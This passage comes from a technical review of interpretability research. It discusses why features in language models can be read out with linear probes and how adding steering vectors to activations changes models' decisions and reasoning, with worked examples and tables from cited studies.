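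The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama and 17 of 81 in Qwen. In Llama, however, 26 layers did almost as well as the best. Comparing two features at a single layer could therefore make one look less linear only because it is most linear at a different layer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found little sign that features are more linear where the model is more competent. They probed for the same label, recovering or failed, on 25 tasks. In LLaMA, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 but did not correlate significantly with the model's accuracy on the task, with or without a chain of thought. On multistep arithmetic, LLaMA was right only 0.4% of the time when it had to answer immediately, yet the probe's AUROC was 0.88. The correlations were at most 0.31 in size, but 25 tasks are too few to rule out a real correlation of that size.

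### Linear readouts

The model computes its word scores by multiplying the last activation by a matrix, and attention also uses a linear map to carry information from one token to another. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that features which pass through these maps must be linear. Suppose a later part of the model computes a feature's value from the activation $h$ as $w \cdot h$. If two texts give the same value, their activations can differ only at right angles to $w$. The value therefore depends only on the activation's component along $w$, whatever the text.

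The proof is correct, but the theorem covers only features that a linear map can already recover. It explains why such a feature has the same direction in every context, but not which features a linear map can recover, which is most of what we want to explain. A linear map can also move a feature without decoding it, and each layer contains an MLP, which is nonlinear. For example, attention could copy a circular feature to another token, where an MLP could decode it.

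Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the final linear map with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20% (guessing would give 1%). In some training runs the model's representations of the numbers formed a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. So a model with a nonlinear readout sometimes develops a linearly decodable representation, but not always. This is good evidence that the readout affects the activations directly before it, but weaker evidence about the middle layers, which have many MLPs after them.

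Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word gives the direction of its feature, so the activation for "France" should point the same way as the activation for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, between 86% and 98% of attention heads matched class words to the right descriptions, depending on the dataset. If this carries over to reasoning, features with a word of their own, such as an answer option or the "Wait" that opens a backtracking passage, should be more linear than features without one, such as being on the right track.

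Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, locate the cause in training. In their simplified model of language, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next word settles all of them. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves gender open, for example, and "king" or "queen" settles it. If $f(x)$ is the last activation for the text $x$ and $g(y)$ is the model's output vector for the word $y$, then

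$$\ln \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big)$$

Suppose the odds of female to male are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with the vector of every text that leaves gender open. The two differences must therefore be identical, except for any component at right angles to all of those text vectors.

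Real language rarely has such constant odds, so Jiang and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't require them. If the text makes clear that the ruler is female, the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and training keeps increasing the dot product to bring that probability closer to zero. They prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then turns the differences for all such pairs towards a common direction. The proof uses a simplified loss and holds the text vectors fixed. In simulations with randomly generated concepts, linear structure appeared even without constant odds, and some of the theory's predictions also held in LLaMA-2.

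Jiang and colleagues say that linearity doesn't depend on the architecture, but their theory assumes a linear readout, in which word scores are dot products. If they mean any architecture with such a readout, their claim is compatible with the MLP readout experiment, which otherwise seems to contradict it.

Both accounts apply best to the end of the model, but linear structure is usually clearest in the middle layers. In Lee and colleagues' survey, nonlinear representations were most common in the last layer.

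### Frequency and stage of training

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, offer the most direct evidence on what separates linear features from others. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear formula could replace the model's computation:

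$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the activation for the subject (France) in a middle layer, and $o$ is the last activation, from which the model produces the object (Paris). The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ come from eight examples and must apply to the whole relation. To score a relation, Merullo and colleagues used the formula to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model then gave the object of a different pair, such as Madrid.

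They compared these scores with how often the subject and object had appeared together in the training text. The correlation was 0.82, higher than for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. For the two OLMo models, the researchers also checked versions saved during training. The same thresholds held, so a relation that was common enough had a good linear formula even early in training.

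A model can answer questions about a relation correctly without representing it linearly. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear formula was correct only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. How the model retrieves these pairs is unknown.

The evidence is still correlational, because nobody has changed the training data to see whether the representations change too. Common relations might also be simpler, which could explain why they are more linear. Extending the result to reasoning features is speculative, because the formula for a relation uses a whole matrix, while a feature has one direction. If the result does extend, models should represent common considerations, such as cost, more linearly than rare ones, such as the principles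 that self-interested parties would agree to in a bargain. Huang and colleagues' five frameworks include both types and could be used to test this, but they pool all five in their main probe scores.

The stage of training may matter as well. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, analysed models at successive points in training and found that concepts became easier to separate linearly as training proceeded, which coincided with their becoming steerable. The timing varied even among similar concepts. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that anger and fear became steerable early in the training of the open model Crystal, while sadness, surprise and disgust did so later, with results that were still inconclusive at the end.

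This may be the same frequency effect, since a model that has trained for longer has also seen every concept more often. The thresholds in Merullo et al. held at every stage of training, which supports this reading. The concepts in She et al. include emotion, style and truthfulness, but none of the reasoning features discussed here. If the pattern extends to reasoning features, those already present in a base model, such as the backtracking direction that later training repurposes, should be more linear than those that appear only with reasoning training.

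### Crowding

The gap that Garg and colleagues found between storing features linearly and reading them linearly comes from interference. If $a_j$ is the vector that feature $j$ adds to the activation and $b_i$ is the probe for feature $i$, the probe's reading is

$$\hat{z}_i = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The first term is the signal, provided that $b_i \cdot a_i$ is about 1. The sum is the interference from the other active features. If $k$ features are active, with strengths between $-1$ and $1$, then having $|b_i \cdot a_j| < \epsilon / k$ for every $j \neq i$ is enough to keep the error in the reading within $\epsilon$.

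How many dimensions does that take? Random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions have dot products of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the largest ones among $m$ features are about $\sqrt{\log m / d}$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon / k$ gives

$$d \approx \frac{k^2 \log m}{\epsilon^2}$$

This is Garg and colleagues' upper bound. A number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for linear reading. They also prove that linear reading needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ dimensions however the features are arranged, so the upper bound can't be improved much. With too few dimensions, many other features must interfere with some feature's probe, and at least $k$ of them shift its reading in the same direction. The probe will then give a wrong reading on a text in which exactly $k$ of those features are active.

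A nonlinear decoder can avoid this by searching for the smallest set of features that explains the whole activation, so it needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions when $k$ of $m$ features are active. With a million features, and ignoring constant factors, going from 10 active features to 100 raises this requirement from about 115 dimensions to 920, while the requirement for linear reading rises from about 1,400 to 138,000.

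The same feature could therefore be easy to read linearly in a simple text and hard to read linearly in a complicated one. A long deliberation that weighs many considerations at once is plausibly one of the hard cases, though this is a guess about $k$, not a measurement.

The effect on probe scores may be much smaller than the bounds suggest. The bounds guarantee accuracy for every combination of $k$ features, including the worst one, whereas AUROC reflects performance over the whole test set. If interfering features push in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical error grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. The bounds also treat all features alike, while a model could give an important feature a cleaner direction at the expense of others. Crowding can therefore explain why some features must be less linear, but not which ones.

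*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) hints at which features are more linear by tracing the computations that produce the representation a probe reads. At layers where probes were accurate, most of the influence ran through a few dominant nodes. This pattern was weaker for truthfulness, which suggests that models spread inferential concepts like it over more pathways. Many reasoning features are at least as inferential as truthfulness, so they may be spread out too.

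### Shape

Some features, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a line. Lee and colleagues cite *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which reports that days and months form circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They also cite a study that found spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in three models, including LLaMA3-8B.

A circle can look perfectly linear to a probe. Suppose that a model places the days at equal distances around a circle, with Monday as day 0:

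$$h_n = \big(\cos(2\pi n/7),\; \sin(2\pi n/7)\big)$$

The projection onto Monday's vector, $(1, 0)$, is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from all the other days, and the same method works for each of them. This is probably why the linear probe succeeded in the modular division experiment whenever the numbers formed a circle.

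But no single direction means "one day later". Going from Monday to Tuesday adds $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding the same vector to Thursday, at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$. This point is well outside the circle, and its angle is about a third of the way back from Thursday to Wednesday.

Reasoning features that count something, such as stack depth or the number of steps left, could have the same problem. Ye and colleagues' results don't show whether depth does, because their probe has a separate vector for each of the 11 depths and could score equally well whether the depths lay on a line or on a curve. Showing that depth is a direction would require predicting the number from a single projection. The five ethical frameworks raise a similar issue, since a mixture of them has four independent proportions and so can't fit on one line.

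A feature with only two values, such as right or wrong, can't be circular in this sense. Separating the two values could still require a curved boundary if each covers several different situations.

### Timing

A probe can't read a feature before the model has computed it. Sahoo and colleagues' probe for reasoning type was perfect by layer 32 but near chance in the first layers, probably because all the prompts ended in the same way. The activation at the last token then starts out identical for every task, and attention has to bring in the information that distinguishes the tasks.

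A linear probe can also miss information because it is at another position in the model. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a small model that reasons in a short series of internal vectors instead of words. In a two-step arithmetic task, linear probes could read the intermediate result throughout these vectors. They mostly couldn't read one of the later inputs there, but they could read it at its own position in the question and at the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model hadn't lost it.

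Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a similar order in a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku, mazes and other grid puzzles by repeatedly refining an internal state. The network isn't a language model, but the study is useful here because it probed for many features in the same network. Probes could read features of the input, such as which Sudoku cells are clues or where the walls of a maze are, from the start. Their accuracy on features of the solution, such as whether a cell is correct or a path is valid, rose with each round of refinement to about 90%. Removing the probes' directions disturbed the network no more than removing random ones, so there is no evidence that the network uses them.

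For language models, the clearest evidence comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was appropriate at about 13% of the decision points, for example when the group had accepted a false statement or didn't know a concept. The model could reason before deciding, and Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict its decision from activations before, during and after the reasoning.

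The probe's AUROC was 0.664 before the reasoning, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. It was between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and 0.976 at the end.

The type of situation, by contrast, became harder for a probe to identify over the course of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent sorted the conversations into five types by what was missing, such as a correction or a definition. A probe identified the type with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 after it. Chance is 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29, so little of the signal was left by the end. Mendi and Bent interpret this as the model first recognising the situation and then working out what to do. The type may still be present in the activations of the conversation itself, since later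 tokens don't change them.

They also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning, and its decision was readable from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. Qwen3-8B can therefore represent linearly, at that position, whether to speak. The most natural explanation for the reasoning version's low early score is that the model hadn't decided yet, though fine-tuning on the decision may also have made its representation more linear.

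The sharp rise at the end is harder to interpret because by then the chain of thought often states whether the model should speak, and a probe could be detecting that text. The experiment also used only 196 examples and four positions in the chain. Most of the probing used three-line excerpts, and in full conversations the decision was somewhat more readable before the reasoning began. Other work has found that models sometimes settle on an answer before their chain of thought, so a late decision isn't universal.

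### Which kinds of feature should be most linear?

Applied to the five kinds of reasoning feature, the explanations give different favourites.

| Explanation | Expected to be most linear | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | Conclusions, and behaviours that open with a typical word | They directly affect the next word's score |
| Frequency in training | Mode and common considerations | Ordinary text is full of calculations, facts and familiar reasons |
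| Stage of training | Mode, and behaviours that base models already represent | The model has had longest to learn them |
| Crowding | Mode | One can read it from a short question, when fewer features are likely to be active |
| Shape | Mode, correctness and yes-or-no conclusions | Two values can fit on one line |
| Timing | Mode early, conclusions late | The model computes them at those points |

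Nearly all of this table is inference. Merullo and colleagues measured factual relations, the results on shape concern calendar terms and numbers, and the bounds on crowding are theorems about idealised activations. Only the prediction that conclusions become readable late is based on a direct measurement, from one model on one task. Mendi and Bent's situation types are only a rough stand-in for an early feature, because they are reasons for speaking and so are closer to considerations than to mode.

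Existing probe scores count against one simple version of the readout account, in which a feature must correspond to a particular next word to be very linear. Correctness corresponds to no such word, yet the best of Zhang and colleagues' probes predict it very well.

Mode does well on most rows, and probes for it score close to 1.0. But experiments by Nabi and by Sahoo and colleagues showed that those probes could be recognising the vocabulary or the dataset. Until someone measures mode on questions that share a format and vocabulary, the match between prediction and score is weak support for any of these explanations.

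## How does adding one direction change a decision?

Reading a feature leaves the model as it was. Steering changes the activation, and with it everything the model goes on to compute from that activation. At a chosen layer and token, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the *steering vector*, and $\alpha$, the *steering strength*, is the number that multiplies it. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. The model's weights stay the same, and the later layers process $h'$ as they would have processed $h$.

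### Layer, tokens, strength and type of edit

The direction of a feature can change with depth, so researchers usually add a vector at the layer they extracted it from. Whether steering works at all can depend on the layer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and similar models towards personas such as a psychopath, and found that steering typically worked at only one or a few layers.

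Researchers agree less about which tokens to steer. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) add the vector at every token of the prompt, while others add it only at the last prompt token or at every token the model writes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that steer only the first few tokens or reduce the strength as the text gets longer.

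The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the model and layer, because activations are much longer vectors in some than in others. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered models towards emotions while the models made economic decisions. They scaled every steering vector to length 1, and the best strengths were still 20–40 in Qwen3-4B, 80–100 in Qwen3-8B and 8–10 in Olmo-3-7B. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies the strength by the length of the current activation, so a strength of 0.3 always adds a vector 30% as long as the activation.

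Researchers can also remove a feature or set it to a fixed value. If $u$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, then $h \cdot u$ is the feature's current strength, and the three edits act as follows on activations with strengths of 1 and 6:

| Edit | New activation | Strength 1 becomes | Strength 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | $h + 4u$ | 5 | 10 |
| Remove | $h - (h \cdot u)u$ | 0 | 0 |
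| Set to 5 | $h + (5 - h \cdot u)u$ | 5 | 5 |

Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount, including those that already have plenty of the feature. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measured this effect in Qwen3.6-27B. With uniform addition, the distance between the activations and their target grew with the steering strength, reaching about 100 for compassion, while two rules that controlled the shift more closely kept it near zero. Removing a direction sets the feature's strength to zero, which need not mean the feature is absent. If activations without the feature have an average strength of 2, removal pushes them below their normal level.

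### A choice between two options

Suppose a model has to choose between a gamble and a sure payment, and $v$ is a vector for risk-taking. The *log-odds* of the gamble are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the payment. They are positive when the gamble is likelier and negative when the payment is. If they depend linearly on the activation, steering changes them to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

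The vector $w$ describes how the log-odds change when the activation moves in each direction. At the end of the model, ignoring normalisation, $w$ is the output vector for one answer minus the output vector for the other, as with "queen" and "king". At earlier layers, $w$ approximates the effect only for small pushes, and it can differ from one text to another.

Suppose the log-odds of choosing the gamble start at $-1.5$ (a probability of 0.18) and $w \cdot v = 0.4$. Each unit of $\alpha$ then adds 0.4 to the log-odds. The two options are equally likely at $\alpha = 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75$, and the gamble is more likely above that. At $\alpha = 8$ the log-odds are $-1.5 + 3.2 = 1.7$, a probability of 0.85. The table compares this case with three others.

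| Case | Log-odds at start | $w \cdot v$ | Flips above | Probability at $\alpha = 0$ | Probability at $\alpha = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for the payment | −1.5 | 0.4 | 3.75 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Strong preference for the payment | −4 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Vector pushes the wrong way | −1.5 | −0.2 | never | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Control direction with no effect | −1.5 | 0 | never | 0.18 | 0.18 |

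At a strength of 8, the same vector flips the mild preference but not the strong one. The *flip rate*, the share of examples whose answer changes, therefore depends on both the vector and how undecided the model was beforehand. A low flip rate on questions with obvious answers is weak evidence that a vector is ineffective.

The vector pushes the wrong way when $w \cdot v$ is negative, which can easily happen with yes-or-no questions. If the examples of risk-taking mostly contained the answer "yes", the vector will partly represent "yes". It may then increase risk-taking on "Would you take the gamble?" but reduce it on "Would you rather have the payment?". *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which such biases explained much of the effect of steering on individual inputs. Some concepts in that work were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector had the reverse effect.

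The control in the last row has no effect because it is orthogonal to $w$. Being orthogonal to $v$ would not be enough. If $w = (0.4, 0.3)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $(0, 1)$ is orthogonal to $v$ but still adds 0.3 per unit. A random vector is usually a safer control because in thousands of dimensions it is nearly orthogonal to almost any given $w$.

How well does this simple account fit real models? Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements that fit a persona. "Yes" was the matching answer for half of them, which guards against the bias just described. They also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. Their formula for the log-odds of a matching answer is

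$$a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{q}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $q$ are fitted constants. Steering and examples simply add up, so a stronger push means that fewer examples are needed to change the model's answer. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

This strongly supports a constant push in log-odds, but only on average, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions. A vector that adds 0.8 to the log-odds per unit of strength on half of the questions and nothing on the rest would look much like one that adds 0.4 on all of them, at least at low strengths, but the first vector would never flip the answers to half of the questions. The fit also holds only for a limited range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, one of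 the models they tried.

### Why the linear account fails at high strength

One reason is *normalisation*. Before each attention or MLP step, and again before the output layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a roughly standard length. The steering vector then has to compete with everything else in the activation. Suppose that $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. After rescaling to length 1, the shares of the two are

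$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{100 + \alpha^2}} \quad \text{for } v, \qquad \frac{10}{\sqrt{100 + \alpha^2}} \quad \text{for } h$$

At $\alpha = 10$, the shares of $v$ and $h$ are both 0.71. Doubling $\alpha$ to 20 raises the share of $v$ only to 0.89 but cuts the share of $h$ to 0.45. Beyond a certain point, increasing $\alpha$ mostly erases the information the activation carried about the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the word scores approach those that the output layer would give for the normalised steering vector alone. In that limit, the model's next word no longer depends on the prompt. With $\alpha = 200$ and a vector for joy, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter".

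They also proved, for a simplified model, that the probability of most words rises with $\alpha$, peaks and then falls, while a few words keep rising. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same pattern. This matters for decisions because the log-odds compare only two answers, and a third word can become more likely than both. Suppose that the sure payment has a score of 0, the gamble has $-1.5 + 0.4\alpha$, and a word associated with the vector, such as "thrill", has $-12 + \alpha$. If the model writes the option with the highest score, it chooses the gamble when $\alpha$ is between 3.75 and 17.5. Above 17.5, it writes "thrill" instead of answering the question. If the gamble's score starts at $-4$ instead, the model chooses the gamble only between 10 and about 13.3. A strength that works for one example can therefore be too weak or too strong for another, and Taimeskhanov and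 colleagues suggest choosing it separately for each prompt.

Nonlinear layers are another reason. The MLPs contain units that switch on and off, and attention can shift from one token to another, so a large push can change $w$ itself. To a better approximation, the change in the log-odds is

$$\alpha\,(w \cdot v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^{\top} H v$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the response curves. For a control direction the first term is zero, but the second may not be. If $v^{\top} H v = 0.05$, the control adds 0.1 at $\alpha = 2$ and 2.5 at $\alpha = 10$, which is enough to flip the mild preference. This is why a control has to have the same strength as the vector it is compared with.

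In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of curvature, using a loss for the intended behaviour instead of log-odds. The most sharply curved directions made up 1–5% of the squared length of their steering vectors. Steering along those directions alone reversed the intended behaviour 53–100% of the time, depending on the condition. Removing them barely changed the vectors (cosine similarity above 0.974) but typically cut their curvature to a quarter.

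Finally, a strong push can produce activations unlike any the model had in training, which the later layers were not trained to process. This happened in the days-of-the-week example, where a straight step left the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along the curve that natural activations follow. In four settings, following the curve moved the model's outputs smoothly from one concept to the next, while following the straight line produced outputs far from the model's normal behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes a formula that assumes the model's abilities decline as activations leave their usual region.

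Keeping the length of the activation fixed doesn't solve the problem. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates an activation's angle from its length and finds that the angle accounts for most of the change in meaning. But when the angle changed a lot, making the activations slightly longer made the text more fluent, reducing perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) by a factor of up to 1.8.

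### Two routes to a changed decision

In the log-odds example, the vector directly changes the scores of the possible answers when the model answers. If the model reasons before answering, steering can also change its decision by changing what it writes, even if the effect on any one word is small. For example, if each sentence has a 1% chance of mentioning the risk of losing and steering raises that chance to 3%, the chance that at least one of 40 sentences mentions it rises from 33% to 70%. Once the text includes "I could lose everything", even an unsteered model may well choose the sure payment.

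*Sparks of Rationality* offers evidence on which route matters more. In one task, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble with stated odds. Without steering, it almost always took whichever option was worth more on average. Tak and colleagues added emotion vectors at layers 25 and 26. Fear made the model gamble less and anger made it gamble more, but in both cases the model still responded to how good the gamble was. Telling the model in the prompt to act afraid had a much cruder effect, making it almost never gamble.

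Making the fear vector stronger changed the model's preferences gradually. When the value of $x$ dollars is modelled as $x^{\rho}$, $\rho$ fell from about 0.95 to about 0.8. If the model weighs probabilities correctly, the certain amount it valued as much as a 50% chance of 100 dollars fell from about 48 dollars to about 42. In coin-flip bets, the weight of losses relative to gains rose from about 1 to about 1.5, so offsetting a possible loss of 10 dollars took a possible gain of about 15. At still higher strengths, the choices began to depend less on what the gamble was worth. Normalisation could explain this, since it shrinks the information from the prompt as the added vector grows.

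Tak and colleagues then compared steering every token the model wrote with steering only the reasoning before its final answer. At a strength of 40, the two had broadly similar effects on risk-taking, the weighting of probabilities and sensitivity to losses. They conclude that much of the influence passes through the reasoning. This fits Mendi and Bent's finding that a model's decision was hardly readable until it had finished reasoning. If the chain of thought ends with "so I'll take the sure payment", the log-odds may be so far from zero that steering the answer makes no difference.

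The comparison is preliminary. It used one model and one steering strength, and no condition steered only the answer. If steering only the answer had worked just as well, steering either part would have been enough. Steering only the thinking also doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because when the model writes its answer, attention also uses the stored activations of the thinking tokens, which still carry the effects of the vector. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model as plain text would separate the effect of the words from that of the stored activations.

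Reasoning changed the effect of steering in other tasks too. In judgments of legal blame, adding an anger vector tended to increase the punishments models recommended when they could reason first. When they couldn't, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models.

A changed answer can also be hard to interpret. Asked to choose between 105 dollars tomorrow and 100 dollars today, an unsteered Qwen3-8B answered that it was indifferent. With a fear vector at strength 100, it chose the 100 dollars today. That choice looks cautious, but it may not express a preference for the money today, because the steered reasoning is full of panic and repetition, with the model repeatedly trying to work out which option is *worse*.

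### What trained vectors do at different layers

The written route is easier to isolate at the last layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and trained only a steering vector, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They placed the vector at different layers in separate runs. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

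| What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| Vector at layer 27 (the last) | 29.4% |
| Vector at layer 26 | 36.9% |
| Vector at layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Vector at layer 16 (the best single layer) | 40.1% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% |
| All the model's weights | 43.8% |

Some of the improvement may come from less random token choice, because the untrained model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token. But the last-layer vector raised accuracy to 38.7% even when the model chose tokens this way.

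A vector added after the last layer can't affect any stored activations, so it can influence later tokens only through the words the model writes. Here, the vector pointed partly along the output vector for "To" (cosine similarity 0.37) and mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

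The same vector was added at every token, but it had most of its effect on the first. This is possible because adding a fixed amount to a word's log-odds changes its probability most when the word is already a plausible choice. Adding 2 takes a word from 50% to 88%, but takes a word at 0.01% only to 0.07%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and helped much less. When the model always chose the most likely token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than adding the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed later words.

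At layer 26 of the Qwen model, one more layer processes the vector. Adding it after that layer's attention step, just before the MLP, preserved over half of the gain, so attention was not the main route. The rest came through a single attention head, but not because the head attended to different tokens. If a head gives token $j$ the weight $a_j$ and transforms its activation with a matrix $V$, then adding $v$ to every token gives

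$$\sum_j a_j V(h_j + v) = \sum_j a_j V h_j + Vv$$

because the weights add up to 1. The head adds the same vector $Vv$ wherever it attends, if one ignores normalisation. Besides "To", this vector favoured words about process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and the symbols that begin comments in Python code.

Normalisation can make a large difference, as it did at layer 24. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 did far worse than those at neighbouring layers, but a vector trained just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25 did about as well as one at layer 25.

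Vectors at earlier layers were harder to explain. Their effects changed direction as they passed through the model and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. But by the end of the model, vectors from all layers except the last had produced similar shifts, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector produced a very different shift, with a cosine similarity to the others of about 0.21. So vectors at different layers can have similar effects on the output even though they point in different directions, and a vector that works at one layer can't simply be moved to another.

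## Can one direction change how a model reasons?

Researchers have used steering to change whether a model works out an answer or recalls it, whether it writes a chain of thought, how often it backtracks, and when it stops reasoning. Adding a single vector usually changes the text in the intended way, but the evidence that it improves the reasoning is much weaker.

### Reasoning or recall

Hong and colleagues tested whether their direction for mode affects how well a model answers. They added it at one layer of each of four base models, at every token of the question, with a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for recall questions. They tuned the size of α on separate validation questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering. The first three datasets contain recall questions and the last three reasoning questions.

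| Model | MMLU-Pro (recall) | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
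| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in the other two, with a median gain of 2.2 points. The comparison has no control direction, so the smaller gains are hard to interpret. A random vector with tuned strength might also raise accuracy by a point. The sign of α also depended on the question's label, so steering gave the model a hint about the type of question.

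The type of question is separated from the dataset only in MMLU-Pro, which was split in two using GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needs. The other four datasets each contain a single type. The split removes differences in format but not in subject, since a physics question is more likely to need a calculation than a history question. The two halves of MMLU-Pro gained the most (7.8 points on average, against 2.0 for the other datasets), so the effect doesn't depend on comparing different datasets. But a direction for technical subjects, rather than reasoning, could produce much the same pattern.

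The best evidence comes from varying α. Positive values improved all four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while negative values improved accuracy on the recall half of MMLU-Pro. If the vector only made the models answer more carefully, the same sign of α would have helped on both.

Hong and colleagues also used GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with numbers and other details changed. Negative steering reduced accuracy more on the variants than on the originals, and slight negative steering improved accuracy on the originals. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised some of the original problems. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they measured only whether the answers were right. If the variants are harder, any disturbance to the model might reduce accuracy more on them than on the originals.

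A further test used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had got wrong and whose activations lay on the wrong side of the boundary for their label. One question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. The model had answered a quarter of the speed, but when steered towards recall it correctly answered that the speed is the same. Steering corrected 21% of the 184 answers. This figure overstates the benefit, because the model had got all of these questions wrong and its accuracy on them could only go up. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so switching to another option at random would correct about 11%.

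### Starting a chain of thought

If a model can already reason step by step, a small intervention at the start might be enough to make it do so. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions twice, asking once for an immediate answer and once for step-by-step reasoning, and looked for the sparse-autoencoder entries whose strength at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts. They then steered with each candidate separately and kept the ones that helped.

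To steer, they raised the strength of entry $k$ from $z_k$ to $z_k'$, decoded both versions, and added the difference to the activation. When only one strength changes, everything else in the decoder's sum cancels:

$$h' = h + (z_k' - z_k)\, d_k$$

This is ordinary steering along one direction, $d_k$, applied only at the first generated token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K test questions, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

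| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer, steered | Asked for a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
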